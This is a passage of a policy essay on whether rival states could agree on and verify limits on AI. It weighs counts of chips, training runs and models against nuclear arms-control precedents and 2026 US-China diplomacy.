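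Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier. They argue that the largest developers would still need special rules, because the newest risks are likely to appear at those companies first. That is a good reason to regulate them, but a rule that covers only the companies at the frontier lets older capabilities spread to developers it doesn't cover.

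The same choice of unit has come up inside the American government. According to Lawfare, officials have been considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. The definition of a frontier developer would determine who had to obey them.

A cap on workloads depends on the same company boundaries. Suppose a developer uses 60 units of computing for capabilities research and 40 to serve its customers, while its parent company uses another 300 to serve other customers. The capabilities share is 60 percent if auditors count the developer alone and 15 percent if they include the parent. Depending on how the law defined the company, a 15 percent cap would require the developer to cut its research computing by three-quarters or not at all.

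## Could rival states agree on the counts and check them?

A government can order its own companies to hand over records but can only ask a rival state for them. An agreement between rivals therefore needs counts that each side can check without learning more than the other will tolerate. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three visits a year and Washington asked for seven, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the only kind that required inspectors.

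Neither number came from a technical calculation. Each reflected a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept.

### Why some weapons are easier to count

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals could often save money by agreeing to the balance of forces that a race would produce. They rarely do, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) identifies monitoring as the main obstacle. A state has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but the same information may threaten its security. For example, an inspector who counts the missiles at a base also learns where the base is and how its owner defends it. Sometimes one side needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely give, so they reach no agreement, even if both would have gained from one.

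The size of this problem depends on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, consider how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how deeply a technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. Missile silos are easy cases because they are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use. Biotechnology is a hard case because, as Daley points out, a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may be full of unrelated commercial secrets. Partly for this reason, the treaty banning biological weapons still has no permanent inspection system.

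The nuclear agreements fit the same pattern. SALT II needed no inspections, and the two countries did not agree to count the warheads actually on each missile until New START, after years of inspecting each other's bases.

### Daley's three warnings

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, places AI between the missile silo and the fermenter. Like a silo, a cluster of thousands of chips is a visible industrial site, and it needs power and cooling. But like a fermenter, the same cluster can have different uses, including serving customers, running permitted research and analysing intelligence.

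Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation. Declared runs could go ahead under monitoring, while undeclared ones would be violations. The threshold would not cap what either side may build. Companies would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed, and a joint technical body would compare these with chip inventories and request access if they did not match. Each country would gain warning of what the other was doing.

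Daley's first warning applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to this case. To confirm the size of a run, a monitor might need to know how many chips a company used, how it connected them and how busy they were. The same data could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which facilities do national-security work. Daley therefore wants monitoring to be "filterable", meaning the inspected country can verify that the monitor collected and kept only what it needed. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but whether anyone could do so for a whole treaty, against a hostile state, is still conjecture.

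The second warning is that better monitoring tools are also better for spying. A program that can detect a hidden training run can also combine innocent-looking reports with satellite images, power use and job advertisements. Weekly totals of chip use, for instance, might reveal when a laboratory starts and finishes its largest runs. A government also has to consider what its rival could infer from stored data a few years later with stronger AI.

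Finally, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley warns that no instrument can determine how much assurance is enough. During the test-ban debates, opponents argued that a country could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, so opponents could stress the assumptions that made cheating look easy while supporters stressed how hard it would be to carry out. Parties to an AI agreement could argue in similar ways over what size of hidden run monitors must be able to find, or how to add up a run spread across several companies.

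The states would also have to agree on how quickly monitors must find a violation. At the speed given earlier, 1,000 H100 chips perform 10^24 operations in about 11 days. Inspectors who checked a site once a month could miss an entire run of the size that the proposed superintelligence treaty would ban. If they discovered the run after the developer had copied the model, they could no longer prevent the violation.

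These problems can make one another worse. A country that fears spying gives less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Critics in the other country then demand more access, and the fear of spying grows. Daley proposes joint technical tests and agreed scenarios for cheating, among other measures, to slow this cycle. This is a good explanation of how negotiations could fail, but the likelihood of failure remains unclear, since rivals faced the same pressures over missiles and still signed several treaties.

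### What the nuclear record suggests

Baker reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2023 after reviewing the systems for verifying limits on missiles, bans on nuclear tests and promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. The strongest system of each kind had no known major failures and detected every known attempt at a serious violation. However, successful cheating might never have come to light.

Weaker systems did fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors at first concentrated on sites that governments had declared. They repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb. An AI agreement that checked only declared data centres would likewise leave secret ones unchecked.

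Baker considered how to check AI training that uses large numbers of specialised chips, partly through mechanisms on the chips themselves. The main obstacles would be secrecy, cost and a lack of precedents. Baker found that none of these need be harder to overcome than problems nuclear negotiators had already solved. For example, nearly all countries have disclosed where their nuclear power facilities are, and the superpowers told each other where they based their nuclear weapons. By Baker's rough calculation, inspecting data centres would cost about as much as countries already accept for nuclear inspections, or less.

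For this conclusion to hold, researchers would first need to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without revealing what their owners do with them. Governments would also need to set up a limited verification system early, with legal powers to close its gaps once they had the political will. The nuclear systems grew this way. Inspectors started with research reactors before they covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

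Baker and Daley disagree less than their tone suggests. Baker's optimism depends on checks that protect secrets, and Daley doubts that such checks would work against a determined state. Baker also wrote before the first reasoning models, and the study's conclusion covers training but not the computation later used to run a model.

### What a verifier would need for each count

Neither ranks the possible AI counts by how hard they are to check, but their arguments suggest the order in the table, from easiest to hardest.

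| What the parties count | What a verifier needs | What the access could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and sales records, visits to data centres | Location and size of sensitive sites |
| Training runs | Records of what the chips did, and for how long | A laboratory's schedule and methods |
| Models | Proof that the model in use is the one on record | The weights, if inspectors handle them directly |
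| Test results | A version of the model with few safeguards | Skills that a rival could copy or prepare against |
| Computation in use | Continuous records of the work a model does | Customers' data, military and intelligence work |

Chips are the closest match to launchers, but counting them may become harder. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it can buy under licence because it was trying to build its own (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As Chinese factories produce more chips, American sales records will cover less of China's total, so inspectors would need access to the factories.

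A simple claim can sometimes replace a detailed count. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives the example of proving that a group of chips only runs finished models and trains nothing. Verifiers would not need to know what the models were doing. But the claim would not account for any capability gained by running them for longer.

China already requires developers to register and test their models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and the United States is developing tests too, so both countries have people who know how to test models. But a government might not want to share results that would show its rival exactly which systems its best model can break into.

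Ansari reviewed twenty ways of governing AI models while they run. They fall into three groups: monitoring what a model does, verifying claims about it and enforcing rules on its use. Fifteen have a commercial technical basis, meaning that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology. The technology may still not be reliable enough for a treaty.

Ansari then asked how well the mechanisms would work against different adversaries, grouped by capability and by whether they develop, operate, use or modify the model. The readiness ratings hold if the operator cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. None of the mechanisms is adequate against a highly capable state that operates the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove controls built into a model, although controls outside it may survive.

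The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second researcher rated the readiness of seven of the mechanisms, giving the same rating for five and a rating one step more cautious for the other two. The finding about states is still important here, because a cloud company can help the government check its customers under a national law, but in a treaty between rivals the company may be working for the government that wants to cheat. Run-time counts are therefore much better suited to domestic law than to a treaty.

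### Is AI the wrong kind of thing to count?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American security think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that treating AI as a weapon to count and cap is a "category error" because AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can draft a legal document, write fraudulent emails and help design proteins in a single day, with "no inspectable change in inventory". In their view, countries really compete over computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, none of which can be inspected or capped.

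They add a political argument. American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while China's ruling party would make sure that its own companies did not. China is also behind in several areas, so it would gain from anything that slowed the leader. Dodge and Hochberg would have the United States deny its adversaries chips, manufacturing tools and cloud computing, without negotiating. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section with the count-and-cap argument, from a conversation with one of them. That has no bearing on whether the argument is right.)

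Nuclear inspections are the best reply to the first argument. Uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, and inspectors have counted it in civilian facilities for decades. They track a material that is hard to obtain and that every bomb needs, rather than trying to judge the purpose of every reactor. Large collections of advanced chips could play a similar role for AI training. The comparison is imperfect, because uranium, unlike chips, gives off radiation that helps inspectors find it, and because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a model but not the uranium needed for a bomb.

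Other writers think inspection would work better than Dodge and Hochberg expect. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* relies on simpler methods, such as inspectors who work inside data centres and question the staff. It compares hiding an unapproved training run there to taking off in a plane without air-traffic control noticing. That is plausible for a known data centre, but these methods don't cover data centres that inspectors have not found.

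Dodge and Hochberg's own policy, export controls, also depends on tracking chips. They admit that some chips evade the present controls, and cite a fraud case in Singapore over the destination of servers and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. If officials cannot track chips well enough to enforce a treaty, they will also struggle to enforce export controls. Export controls still have one advantage over a treaty, because the United States can restrict its own exports without China's consent but would need that consent to count the chips already in China.

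Dodge and Hochberg say that the Soviet Union and Russia complied extremely poorly with arms treaties, while Baker says both superpowers are widely considered to have mostly complied. The missile disputes described earlier partly support both views. The Soviet Union probably broke SALT II with the SS-25, but Russia stayed within START's central limits. A rival might well keep to the main limit in an AI agreement but look for advantages in its definitions.

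The general-purpose objection is therefore strong against any count that depends on what a model is used for. It is much weaker against counts of chips or large training runs, because these don't require separating good uses from bad ones.

### If one side expects to stay ahead

The missile agreements did not require exact equality. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union more launchers, and START let the two countries discount different numbers of bombers. Neither government could expect to win a nuclear war, however many missiles it added, so both had a reason to stop adding them. Daley warns that rivals in AI may have no such reason to stop. If a country believes that a large enough lead would be permanent and decisive, it has little reason to accept even a system of warnings, since warning its rival would weaken the lead.

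Whether a government prefers an agreement to a race depends heavily on how likely it thinks it is to win, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, losing it at −100 and an agreement at 20. If it puts its chance of winning at p, racing is worth 100p − 100(1 − p), so it prefers the agreement only if p is below 60 percent. A government that is ahead and puts its chance at 80 percent will refuse the agreement.

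The answer changes if losing is much worse than winning is good. Goldstein and Salib argue in Lawfare that the winner might gain complete military dominance, while the loser could be annihilated if war broke out. With a loss valued at −400, the same government would prefer an agreement unless its chance of winning was above 84 percent, so the leader with an 80 percent chance would now accept one.

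Some dangers also do not depend on which country is ahead. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, mentions two that concern both countries: a cyber incident caused by AI that one side mistakes for an attack, and small groups using AI to develop biological weapons. Shared dangers like these can support an agreement even without parity, but they are probably a better basis for rules against particular risks than for a limit on overall progress.

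Leaders can also be wrong about how long they will stay ahead. The United States lost its lead in ICBM warheads within a few years of leaving MIRVs out of the 1972 agreement. AI might be different if the leading models speed up research enough to extend their owner's lead. Since nobody knows whether they will, the leader has some reason to protect itself in case it loses that lead.

The country that is behind may have its own reasons to refuse. Weisiger notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that it is harder to combine monitoring with security when nuclear forces are small. The same may be true of computing. When a country with only a few large data centres discloses one, it reveals more of its total strength than a country with many would, and an enemy has fewer targets to attack.

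Each side also doubts that the other would hold back. According to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Vice President JD Vance told an interviewer that he did not know whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause. Verification could help with that doubt, but it would not persuade a government that would rather race even if it knew its rival had stopped.

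### Nuclear limits after New START

Governments were negotiating few numerical limits in 2026. Before New START expired on 5 February, Russian President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing its central limits while Russia and the United States worked on a replacement. President Trump turned the offer down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. No negotiations followed, and in late September Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time, as DeCamp (2026)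 reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

A limit for three countries is harder to agree on than one for two. Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* cites American estimates that China had about 200 warheads in 2020, has about 600 now and could have 1,000 by 2030. If each country could deploy 1,550 warheads, the United States would face 3,100 held by two governments that often act together. If the United States could instead match their combined total, Russia and China would each have to accept about half the American number. According to the paper, there is no stable balance between these positions. It proposes looser political benchmarks and exchanges of data about each country's forces and plans.

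The Arms Control Association's Daryl Kimball proposes instead that the five main nuclear powers freeze their forces at the present size and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles. The warhead promise would still need a counting rule and inspectors to check it, although the plan sounds simpler than a new treaty.

On 19 November, Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they announced no plans for arms control talks. China has consistently rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries.

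### What the United States and China have said about AI

During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Both announcements describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, but neither mentions a limit, a unit for counting or inspections.

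After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were a good thing. Bessent went further, telling CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that American laboratories still needed to keep their technological lead. Neither government has explained how the military understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

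Such a rule would be very hard to verify because it has no unit to count, and an observer who sees a missile strike cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target. The incident channel is more practical and could get officials used to sharing information about AI failures. But it gives neither country a right to inspect anything, so it falls well short of even the limited first system that Baker recommended.
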